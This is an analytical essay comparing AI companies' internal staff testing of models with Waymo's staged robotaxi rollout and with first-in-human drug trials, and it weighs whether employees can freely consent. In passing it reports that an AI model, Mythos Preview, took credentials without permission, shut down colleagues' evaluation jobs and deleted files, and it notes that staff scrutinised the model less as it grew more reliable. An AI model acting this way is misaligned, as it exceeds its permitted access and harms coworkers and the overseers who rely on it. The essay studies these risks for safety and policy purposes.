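The public also gets access in stages. In Dallas, Waymo admitted nearly 150,000 people from a waiting list over about six months before it opened the service to everyone in August 2026 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

The benefit of using employees as passengers is unclear. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) says they give feedback on the service and the ride, which is useful for a taxi company but is mostly not evidence about safety. That evidence comes from the car's own records, which would be much the same whoever the passenger was. Limiting rides to employees does keep the number of trips down, and it puts the passenger's share of the risk on people who know the system is new.

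Keeping the number of trips down also limits what the company can find. Waymo told California's regulator that rides hailed by its employees covered 59,886 miles in one reporting period in 2019, with a human still at the wheel. By October 2025, according to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, or the 2019 distance roughly every five hours.

### School buses and roadworks

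Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but from September 2025 some of them started again too soon. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

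Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case came on 22 September. No employee phase that ended before August could have found this fault, because it did not exist yet. A small phase after August would probably have missed it too. Waymo knows of 12 police citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is one for every 1.2 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of receiving one, and in 59,886 miles the chance is about 5%. Police surely missed some cases, so the chance of noticing the fault was higher than 5%, but still low.

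No collision resulted. Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November and then declared a recall. But a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citation since March.

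On motorways, the long employee phase seems to have missed a fault it could have caught. In April and May 2026, five to six months after public rides began, Waymo's cars drove into motorway construction zones at least 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers software going back to March 2022, which suggests that the weakness was there while employees were riding. Five of the 13 cases happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on another day near San Francisco. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so if it misreads a road closure, many cars can make the same mistake in a day, and months can pass without any cases. For a fault like that, the number of different closures the cars have encountered matters more than their mileage.

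### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. At about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive faster than the workers could answer them. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area that day and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some for unrelated reasons such as ordinary congestion. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

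Most of the people who suffered were outside the cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The city concedes that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

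Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A trial with a few dozen cars would not have produced it, because the remote workers would have kept up with the confirmation requests. The problem came partly from a rule made for the small early fleet, which became a hazard once the fleet was large. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the requests as a precaution during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

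City transport and fire officials, rather than passengers, had given warnings. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that these officials documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping in traffic before California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. An employee in the back seat mainly notices that the car has stopped, while a firefighter outside can see that it is blocking the street.

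Some incidents involve cars with no passengers, such as the one that met a flooded road in April 2026 and prompted a recall. In January 2026, a Waymo with no specialist on board hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records minor injuries and opens an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough given the children on the street at drop-off time. A careful human driver might also have hit the child. Either way, employees' comments on their own rides would be unlikely to show whether the car was cautious enough.

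These documents make employee phases look worse than they probably are. Regulators record what goes wrong in public service, but Waymo has no comparable duty to publish the faults that employees found and it fixed. Most of those faults are not public, so nobody outside the company can work out what share of all faults the employee phases caught.

### How much of this applies to AI agents

The lesson about inattention is the one that applies best to AI agents. Krafcik said that the better a driver-assistance system becomes, the more likely people are to trust it too much. Anthropic's employees likewise gave Mythos Preview more access and less scrutiny because it was more reliable than earlier models. A driver may have only a few seconds to react, and the Google team cited an NHTSA study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to take back control. Someone supervising an agent often has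 minutes or hours, and can undo some kinds of damage. But an engineer who looks up after an hour has to reconstruct what the agent has been doing, whereas a driver can see the road immediately. An AI company could easily repeat Google's test by recording how long employees look at an agent's request before they approve it.

A machine that asks a person for permission can still make a dangerous mistake if the person answers wrongly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus in January 2026, before any other vehicle did. The car then asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus. An AI agent that pauses for an employee's approval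 likewise depends on the employee answering correctly. An employee running dozens of agents may also face a backlog of requests, as Waymo's remote workers did during the San Francisco power cut. A backlog of agent requests is less dangerous because a waiting agent doesn't block ambulances, unless the employee clears it by approving everything.

A good record under supervision also doesn't prove that a system would be safe without it. When Musk proposed using Tesla's mileage to show that its cars would be safe unsupervised, Koopman objected in Fortune (2024) that a human driver had been supervising for all of it. Similarly, when employees approve an AI agent's actions one by one, the record reflects their judgment as well as the agent's. Waymo sensibly goes back to employee-only rides when it takes the specialist out of the car. Its full answer to inattention was to remove the need for a driver,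 which took years. It gave up on driver assistance in 2013 and first offered the public driverless rides in 2020.

The need for millions of miles applies less to AI agents, since a large staff can complete a million agent runs in weeks. The school-bus fault is a more useful warning for AI companies, because a single update to one component made a harmless old feature dangerous. An agent's model, tools and permissions all change often, and each change makes the earlier staff phase weaker evidence of the agent's safety.

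The biggest difference between self-driving cars and AI agents is how early they put outsiders at risk. A car's first driverless trip on a public street endangers pedestrians even if every passenger works for the company. The company can avoid this only by keeping the car on a test track, where it won't meet real traffic such as school buses. An agent also puts outsiders at risk once it can reach their systems, but it can do a lot of real work before then. Employees can have it fix bugs or analyse data on machines with no outside connection, so an AI company can learn from real use for weeks before it puts any outsider at risk.

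## What first-in-human drug trials catch and miss

Drug developers also try a new product on a small group before the public gets it, and regulators have written detailed rules for this. A first-in-human trial is the first test of a new drug in people, usually healthy volunteers. It is part of phase I, the earliest stage of human testing. According to *The clinical investigator-subject relationship*, a phase I study usually involves 20 to 100 people and lasts a few months.

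### How the trial works

The first dose given to people should have almost no effect. Researchers find the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and calculate the dose that would give a person the same exposure. They may also estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people. They then lower the starting dose further to allow for uncertainty, for instance when the drug is a new type or has long-lasting effects. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) tells developers to start healthy volunteers below the dose at which they expect the drug to work, unless they have a strong scientific reason not to.

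Volunteers take the drug in small groups. One person in each group receives it first, often alongside another who gets a placebo, and if all is well after a wait, the researchers dose the rest. They review the whole group's results before giving the next group a higher dose. Once single doses seem tolerable, new groups take the drug repeatedly for days or weeks.

Researchers must set the maximum exposure and the stopping rules in advance, and a regulator and an ethics committee review the plan before anyone takes the drug. In a healthy-volunteer trial, dosing should stop after one serious reaction that the drug could have caused, or after two severe but less dangerous reactions in the same group. A reaction is serious if it kills someone, threatens their life, causes lasting disability or puts them in hospital.

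First-in-human trials are designed to find doses that people can tolerate and to learn how the body handles the drug, not to prove that it is safe for patients. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* states more bluntly that the goal is "precisely to induce harm" in order to learn about tolerability. Under the European guideline, however, it is inappropriate to push healthy volunteers to the highest dose they can tolerate.

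### How often volunteers come to serious harm

Serious harm is rare in phase I trials. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues studied 394 of these trials that Pfizer ran at its own sites between 2004 and 2011. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, reports that 34 of the 11,028 participants had a serious adverse event. The researchers attributed 11 of these events to the drug (about one per 1,000 participants), seven to study procedures such as tests, and 16 to neither. No volunteer died or suffered lasting disability because of a drug.

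*Risks of phase I research with healthy participants*, a systematic review by Johnson and colleagues, covers 475 published trials with 27,185 participants. At least three-quarters of the trials had no serious adverse events. Mild and moderate adverse events were common, with a median of more than one per participant.

These figures are reassuring about the typical trial but much less informative about the worst one. A few disastrous trials would not change a median. Everyone in a trial takes the same drug, so a catastrophe is likely to harm several people at once, and the number of trials matters more than the number of participants for estimating that risk. By the rule of three, 394 trials without a death or lasting disability are still compatible with a rate of up to one such outcome per 131 trials. Phase I also includes later studies, such as tests of how food affects a drug, so a first-in-human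 trial may be riskier than the average Phase I trial.

Both data sets also have gaps. Emanuel's 11,028 participants were 4,620 people, some of whom enrolled more than once, and those who had a bad experience were probably less likely to come back. Johnson and colleagues could count only published trials, and they ask for more openness about the rest. Neither data set includes the two best-known disasters, which happened in London and Rennes.

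### TGN1412 in London

TGN1412 was an antibody that directly activated T cells, a type of white blood cell. In animals it had mainly boosted the T cells that restrain the immune system. Parexel, a contract research company working for the developer TeGenero, first gave it to people on 13 March 2006, in a unit at Northwick Park Hospital. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) describe what happened to the men in the trial in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. They were intensive-care doctors and other specialists who took over the men's treatment and had no ties to either company.

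Starting at 8 a.m., eight healthy men received infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of salt water. Five of the six men given the drug developed severe headaches about an hour after their infusions, and all six had muscle pain in the lower back within 95 minutes. Their immune systems were releasing large amounts of inflammatory signalling molecules. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours. One man's lungs were failing 12 hours after the infusion, and by 16 hours all six were in intensive care. All six survived, though two needed organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

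Dosing the men in quick succession made the accident much worse. The last infusion would have begun about 70 minutes after the first, and the earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so almost everyone had received the drug before anyone could have felt ill. If Parexel had dosed one man and waited two hours, it would have seen that something was wrong and could have spared the other five.

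The trial revealed the danger before any patient took the drug, and a few people were enough to reveal it because everyone who received the drug reacted. An intensive-care unit on the same site probably saved lives. But Parexel was poorly prepared to learn quickly. It sent blood samples to an outside laboratory, as the study plan required, so the results were not available while the men were getting worse.

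Researchers used animal tests to calculate a safe dose, but the calculation was badly wrong. Suntharalingam and colleagues report no detectable toxic or inflammatory effects in the earlier tests. A later review, *TGN1412*, argues, however, that low-level release of inflammatory molecules in primates should have prompted more caution. It suggests that a subtle difference between the human and primate versions of the drug's target may explain why people reacted so much more strongly.

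The UK government asked a group led by the medical scientist Gordon Duff to recommend changes. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports the most obvious one, which was to give the first dose of such a drug to one person and wait long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else. The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on these risks in 2007.

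### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes

Nine years later, another company tested a drug on dozens of people without serious harm before the drug killed one. BIA 10-2474, from the Portuguese firm Bial, blocked an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances, and Bial hoped it would relieve nerve pain. Biotrial, a specialist company, ran the trial in Rennes. The French medicines agency, ANSM, later set up an expert committee to find out what had gone wrong.

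According to ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), Biotrial began in July 2015 with single doses of 0.25 mg, about 1/400 of the highest dose the animal results seemed to support. It raised the dose to as much as 100 mg, and one person in each group took the drug before the rest. From October, further groups took 2.5, 5, 10 and then 20 mg daily for ten days, with everyone in a group starting together. Including a separate study of the effects of food, 84 people took the drug in these groups, and none was seriously harmed.

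On 6 January 2016 six more volunteers started on 50 mg a day. On the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose, one of them was hospitalized, seriously ill. At 8 the next morning Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose without waiting for the results of the sick volunteer's brain scan. It then stopped the dosing. The sick volunteer was brain-dead within three days of falling ill. Four of the other five developed headaches, and some of them had trouble with balance or memory. The fifth reported no symptoms. Two of the four still had symptoms when they left the hospital in Rennes.

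Results from earlier volunteers should have changed the plan. From the animal results, Bial could expect the drug to block the enzyme completely at between 10 and 40 mg, but in people 5 mg blocked it almost completely. The group in which a volunteer died was taking 50 mg, ten times the dose that seemed necessary. The plan was to double that to a maximum of 100 mg, which the committee called "absolutely excessive".

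The last dose increase was also the steepest among the repeated-dose groups, multiplying the previous dose by two and a half instead of doubling it. Blood tests in the 20 mg group showed exposure rising faster than the dose, but the plan allowed the 50 mg group to start based on measurements from the 10 mg group. In some of the 50 mg volunteers, the drug was still building up on the fifth and sixth days.

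The stopping rule was also weak. Biotrial had to end the trial if four of the eight people in a group reacted severely, but two of the eight were taking a placebo, so in practice four of the six people taking the drug had to react severely.

Some of this is hindsight. The committee found nothing in the animal studies, done in four species, that should have kept the drug from being tested in people. Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (2016) quotes the committee's lead author, Bernard Bégaud, as saying that the rules "generally seem to have been respected", but following them was evidently not enough to keep the volunteers safe.

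The good safety record of similar drugs was also misleading. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that hundreds of research participants had taken other drugs that block the same enzyme without similar harm. US and European regulators concluded that BIA 10-2474 had harmed participants by acting on something other than that enzyme.

*The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* reports that an expert from the UK regulator said the Rennes death had led to the revised European guideline of 2017. Under the revision, one person should receive the drug first in repeated-dose groups as well. Researchers should adapt the plan to earlier volunteers' results and generally keep healthy people within the range in which the drug has its intended effect. The guideline's rule of stopping after one serious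 reaction would have prevented the dosing on 11 January, provided Biotrial accepted that the drug was a possible cause.

Dosing one volunteer first in Rennes would have helped only if the others had waited long enough before starting. If that volunteer had started one day early, the others would have taken four doses by the time the first volunteer fell ill. For them to have taken none, they would have had to start five days after the first volunteer.

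### What appears only among patients

Even a trial that follows every rule will miss most uncommon side effects. The table gives the chance of seeing a reaction at least once among six people, the typical number who take one dose level, and among 90, the total number who took BIA 10-2474. The figures in the last column are high estimates because they assume that all 90 take a dose that can cause the reaction.

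| People who would react | Chance of seeing it among 6 | Chance of seeing it among 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10 | 47% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 9% |

Six people without a reaction therefore prove little. At 95% confidence, the risk at that dose could still be as high as 39%.

The volunteers also differ from the patients who will take the drug. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) analysed 12 studies by the drug company Bayer, mostly of heart and circulation medicines. All 496 subjects were healthy men, with an average age of about 34. Most people with heart disease are much older, and many take several other medicines that could interact with a new one. Researchers leave out such people because their illnesses and other drugs would add to the danger and make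 the results harder to interpret. Volunteers also take the drug for only days or weeks, whereas a patient may take it for decades.

Volunteers may not report every symptom they feel, and unreported symptoms won't appear in the results. A symptom can end someone's participation, and McManus and Fisher (2018), who interviewed 131 healthy volunteers in the US, describe a concern that people who take part for the money keep quiet about symptoms.

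Later trials test the drug on patients, usually in much larger numbers, but they also miss some safety problems. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research in which about a third of new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, such as a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that of 52 cancer drugs the US regulator approved through a faster route between 2011 and 2020, 36 later needed some safety action, the first typically after about two years.

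Most of the safety actions for the cancer drugs were new warnings, and only two of the 52 drugs left the market for safety reasons, so a safety action does not mean that approval was a mistake. It would also be unfair to blame phase I for problems that the later trials missed too. But if the whole sequence of trials misses this much, testing a drug on a few dozen healthy people at the start can't show that it is safe for patients.

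### Vaccine makers' employees in 2020

In 2020 the Chinese company Sinovac offered its experimental Covid-19 vaccine to about 2,000 to 3,000 employees and their families while the final trials were still running, and about 90% accepted, its chief executive Yin Weidong told Reuters in an interview published by Dawn. Yin said that taking it was voluntary. Fortune (2020) reported that Sinovac did this under a government emergency programme that let certain groups receive unproven vaccines. Sixth Tone's *Experimental COVID-19 Vaccines Given to Hundreds of Thousands of Chinese* (2020) lists medical workers, border inspectors and employees of the technology company Huawei among the others with access.

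Yin said Sinovac did this because an outbreak among the staff could interrupt production. Learning about the vaccine was not the main purpose. Sinovac therefore had a business reason to continue regardless of what it observed, as does an AI company whose engineers depend on the model they are testing.

Caixin's *Sinovac Gives Its Covid-19 Vaccine to Thousands of Employees* (2020) reports that Sinovac asked recipients about their health and warned them about possible reactions, which Yin described as rare. Asking about recipients' health can help show how common immediate, dramatic reactions are. If 2,700 people took the vaccine and none had such a reaction within hours, the risk was probably below one in 900. This estimate needs no comparison group, because healthy people very rarely have such sudden symptoms on any given day.

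Common complaints such as headaches are harder to attribute to a drug, because people get them anyway. In Emanuel's data, nearly a fifth of all adverse events happened on the first day of a study. One suggested reason is that volunteers had just given up coffee, alcohol or cigarettes. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 24 studies of medicines in ordinary use, none of which had a comparison group. In one, 40% of people had an adverse event, but the study cannot show how many of them would have been ill without the medicine.

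The vaccinated staff could reveal even less about whether the vaccine worked. If one person in 10,000 would have caught the virus during the period, a group of 2,700 unvaccinated people would have had a 76% chance of no infections, so the absence of infections among staff would have been almost no evidence for the vaccine. The few hundred who declined it were not a fair comparison group, since some may have declined because they were already unwell.

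AI companies also often lack a comparison group. Anthropic, for instance, had no group working without AI to check its staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain. A company could easily create a comparison group by giving a new model to a random half of its teams for two weeks while the rest kept the old one. It could then see whether deleted files, leaked data or missed deadlines were more common with the new model.

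### How far the comparison with AI holds

Increasing exposure gradually, as drug trials do, transfers well to AI. So does writing stopping rules in advance, because a company that hasn't decided what would make it stop can always find a reason to continue. Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, with its small first group, already resembles giving a drug to one volunteer first.

The Rennes trial suggests why that check was too short. A day's wait would have revealed the danger of TGN1412, which made people ill within about an hour, but not that of BIA 10-2474, which harmed people after five days of repeated doses. The worst incidents with Mythos Preview also came only with longer and heavier use. A small group would have had to use the model that heavily for some time before their experience was much of a guide to the risks for everyone else.

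Exposure to an AI agent is harder to measure than exposure to a drug, which researchers can measure by the dose in milligrams and the level in the blood. It depends on how many people use the agent, how long it runs, what it can access and how closely anyone watches it. There is no agreed way to decide whether ten employees whose agents can use the internet amount to more exposure than a thousand whose agents cannot. A company can still increase one of these factors at a time and check the results before the next increase. Better measurement would not guarantee safety, though. Biotrial knew its doses to the milligram, and its trial still went from apparent safety to a death after one dose increase.

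A drug also acts almost entirely on the person who takes it, while an AI agent can damage the systems of people who never agreed to a trial. Each dose works once, but someone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as they have computers for, and the company's stopping rules won't apply to those copies. Copying does help testers, who can run the same model on the same task a hundred times and restore the machine after each attempt, which they can't do with a human volunteer.

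Drug trials also have the advantage that the product stays the same. Bial gave its animals and volunteers the same highly purified substance, whereas Anthropic kept changing Mythos Preview while its staff used it.

A drug that healthy volunteers tolerate must normally still go through trials on patients before a regulator will allow its sale. Software companies can skip the equivalent stage, as Google did with Buzz.

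## Whether employees can freely agree

It is hard to tell whether employees who agree to try a new AI model have agreed freely, because those who refuse still have to work for the company that offered it. Someone who turns down a drug trial, by contrast, loses only the fee. This problem would matter less if employees ought to go first anyway, and there is a serious argument that they should.

### The argument that builders should go first

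The argument rests on four claims: employees understand the risk best, they chose the work, they gain if the product succeeds, and people who create a risk should bear it before others do. All four are fairly convincing for a researcher who helped train the model and owns shares in the company. They are less convincing for a receptionist at the company, or for contractors employed by an outside agency, who may also be given early access.

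A researcher knows more than a customer about how models fail, but the early versions of Mythos Preview surprised even Anthropic's experts. A receptionist may have heard a few warnings informally, and a contractor may know only what their agency tells them.

The researcher also chose the work and could probably find another job in the industry. However, people accept a job as it is when they join, and AI jobs have changed quickly. An engineer who joined to work on a chatbot did not agree at that point to share a network with an agent that sometimes takes credentials without permission. The receptionist agreed to run a front desk, a job that would have been much the same at a law firm. The contractor may not have chosen the client.

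The gains are very unequal. Suppose a successful model raises the value of the company's shares by 10%. A researcher with $5 million in shares gains $500,000, a receptionist with $20,000 in shares gains $2,000, and a contractor gains nothing. Yet any of them could be harmed just as badly if the model published their private files. The researcher is the fairest person to expose to this risk because they gain the most. But they also have a reason to play down a fault that would delay the release, so their reports may be unreliable.

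The claim that people who create a risk should bear it first is morally the strongest, but it applies to the fewest people. It applies to the executives who decided to build the model and the researchers who trained it, but hardly to the receptionist. It also does not justify exposing outsiders to the risk, however much of it the builders accept themselves.

So the argument supports giving a risky model first to a small group of researchers and senior managers, but not to everyone who works in the building. Before giving it to the rest of the people who work there, the company needs either their real consent or good evidence that the risk is no greater than in other office work.

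### Scientists who experimented on themselves

Medical researchers acted on this argument for a long time. The health economist Susan Hurley writes that the developers of early cholera, typhoid and polio vaccines tried them on themselves. In a 2012 review, Weisse found eight deaths among 465 documented self-experiments from the past two centuries, according to Endocrine News' *Mad Scientists*.

That is about one death in 58 experiments. By contrast, no drug killed any of the 4,620 people in the Pfizer trials that Emanuel and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough, because several of the self-experimenters who died were working with infectious diseases, and people are more likely to record a dramatic experiment than a dull one. Still, expertise and a personal stake did not keep these scientists safe.

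The closest precedent for dogfooding is probably Medicinalco, a Danish drug company whose pharmacologists routinely took its new drugs in the 1940s. Two of them were testing disulfiram as a treatment for intestinal worms when they felt ill after drinking alcohol. They accidentally discovered a treatment for alcohol dependence because they lived normally while taking the drug.

The pharmacologists went by the name "Death Battalion". Anyone who gave a blood sample got a glass of port, and the most prolific self-experimenter won a plastic skeleton at the annual dinner dance. Hurley reports no pressure on anyone, and the pharmacologists probably enjoyed themselves. But anyone who preferred not to take untested drugs would have stood out, and it is hard to object to something that colleagues treat as a joke.

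Leaders don't always share the risk they promise to share. The members of a commission investigating yellow fever pledged to let mosquitoes bite them, to share the risk with the people they experimented on. Jesse Lazear let himself be bitten and died. Walter Reed, who directed the experiments and had joined the pledge, never exposed himself. Hurley finds no evidence that Reed pressured Lazear to take part. The equivalent in an AI company would be a director who announces that "we" are testing a new agent, but whose own files the agent can't access.

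*The Nuremberg Code*, the best-known text on research ethics, came out of the trial of Nazi doctors and appears to make an exception for self-experimenters. Principle 5 forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects."

Annas (2010), in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, argues that the prosecution had a tactical reason for wanting the exception. It hoped to stop the defendants from pointing out that the US government's own military experiments, especially Reed's, had also knowingly risked lives. Annas thinks the judges should have left the exception out, which seems right because a doctor's willingness to die does not make an experiment any less dangerous for the other people in it. Even if the exception were sound, it would cover only the physicians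 who run an experiment, not their technicians. Similarly, a chief executive who uses a new model all day may sincerely believe it is safe, but this does not protect the receptionist who uses it too.

Some self-experiments are much easier to defend. Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *Self-censorship*, discuss Beata Halassy, a virologist who treated her own recurrent breast cancer with viruses she prepared in her laboratory while her oncologist monitored her. The tumour shrank, surgeons removed it, and she had been in remission for 45 months when she published the case. Halassy understood the treatment, chose to take it and stood to benefit from it. Pugh and colleagues think people are mostly entitled to take such risks with themselves, provided they don't endanger others and are not doing research.

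They see stronger reasons for a formal consent process when the self-experimenter belongs to a team, because other people may then control the decision. This is nearly always true when staff use an AI model, since managers decide who gets the model and what it may access, and other employees are affected by the results.

### What employees need to be told

*Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* explains that the Belmont Report, a founding document of US research ethics, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. People also need to be able to withdraw, since they usually understand a risk better after a week of exposure than at the start.

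Lack of information can make consent worthless even when nobody applies pressure. Ellen Roche was a 24-year-old technician at the Johns Hopkins Asthma and Allergy Center. In 2001 she volunteered for a Johns Hopkins study of how deep breaths relax the airways, in which she inhaled a chemical called hexamethonium. *Knapp appoints committee to investigate research ethics* (Gitlin, 2002) reports that she was in intensive care five days later and died on 2 June.

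The US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) sent five staff and several outside experts to investigate. According to OHRP's letter to the university, *Human Subjects Protections Under Multiple Project Assurance (MPA) M-1011* (2001), the consent form called hexamethonium a "medication" even though the US drug regulator had never approved it for inhalation and the supplier had labelled it for laboratory use only. The form did not mention possible lung damage. The researchers and the ethics committee had both missed published evidence of that danger, which OHRP said was easy to find.

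Roche was the third person to inhale the chemical, hexamethonium. The first had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. The researchers did not report this promptly, and they gave hexamethonium to the second person before the first person's symptoms had cleared.

Johns Hopkins responded by setting up a committee on employees and students as research subjects, and Roche's death is now a standard example of the dangers of using them. But Hurley knows of no evidence that anyone pressured Roche to volunteer, and the failures OHRP found in the study mostly concerned information and review. Roche worked at a centre for asthma and allergies, so she was surely better placed than most volunteers to understand a study of the airways. That didn't help her, because the people running the study hadn't found out about the danger. Similarly, employees can understand an AI model's risks best only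 if the company looks for those risks and tells them what it finds.

Before employees start using a model, the company should tell them what the model has already done wrong, what it can access and who will read the records of their work. If one team sees it take credentials it was not supposed to have, the next team needs to know before starting. The company also needs to keep employees informed as the model changes. Mythos Preview kept changing during internal use, so what employees knew about the February version may have been wrong by March.

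Employees also have to understand what they are told. OHRP criticised Johns Hopkins for consent documents that were too complex for some subjects to follow, and a receptionist would have the same trouble with a system card of several hundred pages. Employees would probably learn more from a short account of one real incident, including what the user asked for and what the model did instead.

### When refusing has a price

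Refusing can have bad consequences for an employee even if nobody makes a threat. Research ethics therefore distinguishes coercion from undue influence, which occurs when pressure or rewards from someone with power over a person make that person's consent unreliable. According to *The shell game*, the Belmont Report reserves "coercion" for an overt threat of harm, although ethics committees often use it much more loosely.

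*Payment in challenge studies* describes a stricter test from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. A proposal is coercive if it would leave the person worse off than they would otherwise be and they have no reasonable alternative to accepting it. By this test, a bonus for using a new model is not coercive, since anyone who declines is no worse off, but telling someone to use it or lose their job may be. The same threat could coerce a receptionist with rent to pay but not a researcher with three other job offers. A contractor whose agency can replace them overnight is in the weakest position.

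Undue influence is harder to see. Wenzhou-Kean University's *Research in the Workplace* (2024) gives the example of employees who feel they should take part because everyone else in their department is. People who are used to a practice like this may not regard it as pressure. Gitlin quotes Howard Egeth, a Johns Hopkins psychologist, who did not think "pressure" was the right word for giving students extra credit for taking part in experiments, since at many universities it was "sort of a requirement". Michael McCloskey, a member of the new committee, thought students needed another way to earn the same credit with the same amount of work.

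The same remedy would work in an AI company. If Anthropic's staff were right about their fourfold gain in productivity, an engineer who stopped using AI would do a quarter as much work as before, and even a fair-minded manager would notice. The engineer would lose much less by continuing with the previous model. A company that wants refusal to be a real choice should keep the previous model running during the staff phase and compare its users only with one another.

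Employees will find it harder to refuse a risky AI system if their company requires them to use AI or counts their use of it in performance reviews. Usage figures don't distinguish an employee who avoids a new agent because it deletes files from one who hasn't made the effort to learn it. The employer may have good reasons for wanting everyone to use AI, but it can meet that goal by counting use of any approved model, so that nobody has to use the riskiest one to get a good review.

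A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that employees agreed freely. About 90% of those offered Sinovac's experimental vaccine took it. They may have wanted protection during an epidemic, or they may not have wanted to disappoint the company. An outside researcher could distinguish the two by asking staff anonymously whether they would rather have declined.

Suppose a survey finds that one in ten employees would rather not use an AI model. If people decide independently and feel free to refuse, the chance that nobody in a team of 50 declines is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. So if nobody on such a team has declined, its members probably do not feel free to refuse.

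An employee who stops using an agent is also less protected than a volunteer who leaves a drug trial. The volunteer gets no more of the drug, but the employee still shares a network with colleagues who use the agent. When Mythos Preview shut down evaluation jobs belonging to a user's colleagues, those colleagues were affected whether or not they had chosen to use it themselves. The company therefore has to protect employees who decline, for example by keeping the agent away from their files.

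### How research rules treat employees

ICH, the body that sets international standards for drug trials, includes employees of the pharmaceutical industry among its examples of vulnerable participants in its guideline on good clinical practice. The current version took effect in the European Union in July 2025. ACRP's *Vulnerable Participants/Subjects* reproduces the guideline's definition, which covers people whose willingness to volunteer may depend unduly on the hope of benefits or on the fear that senior members of a hierarchy will retaliate if they refuse. Other examples include junior laboratory staff and members of the armed forces.

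Drug companies' own employees are thus on a list of people who need extra protection, although by software companies' reasoning they would be the obvious first users. The definition covers what people expect, "whether justified or not", so employees who fear punishment for refusing are vulnerable even if their manager honestly intends not to punish anyone. Companies need to give employees reasons to believe they won't be punished, such as keeping their managers from finding out who refused.

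US federal rules are less specific. The Common Rule, the main US policy for research on people, requires researchers to minimise the possibility of coercion and undue influence when they ask for consent. But *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling “Invested Parties” in Large-Scale Clinical Studies* (Owens, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) points out that the federal rules do not specifically address employees or researchers who experiment on themselves. The Common Rule also mainly covers research that the federal government funds or conducts, so it usually wouldn't apply to an AI company testing its own product with its own money.

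Universities have filled the gap with their own rules. UNMC's *Research Involving Employees as Subjects* forbids making participation in research part of anyone's job, and says that researchers should not choose employees merely because they are convenient. It also strongly discourages researchers from recruiting people who work for them. The University of Utah (2022) does not let researchers invite employees personally, but it allows approved flyers. Northeastern University's *Research involving employees, colleagues, and/or subordinates* (2025) warns that colleagues of equal rank may also take part for the wrong reasons, such as friendship or the hope of a favour in return.

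Staff use of a new AI model would break several of these rules if they applied. Companies choose employees as first users partly because they are convenient, and a team leader who asks everyone to try the new agent by Friday is recruiting subordinates in person. Owens and colleagues found that such policies are inconsistent and often vague, and they suspect that many institutions wrote them more to manage their own risk than from a considered view of ethics. So a company need not copy each rule, but it should take seriously the common worry behind them, that people find it hard to say no to their boss.

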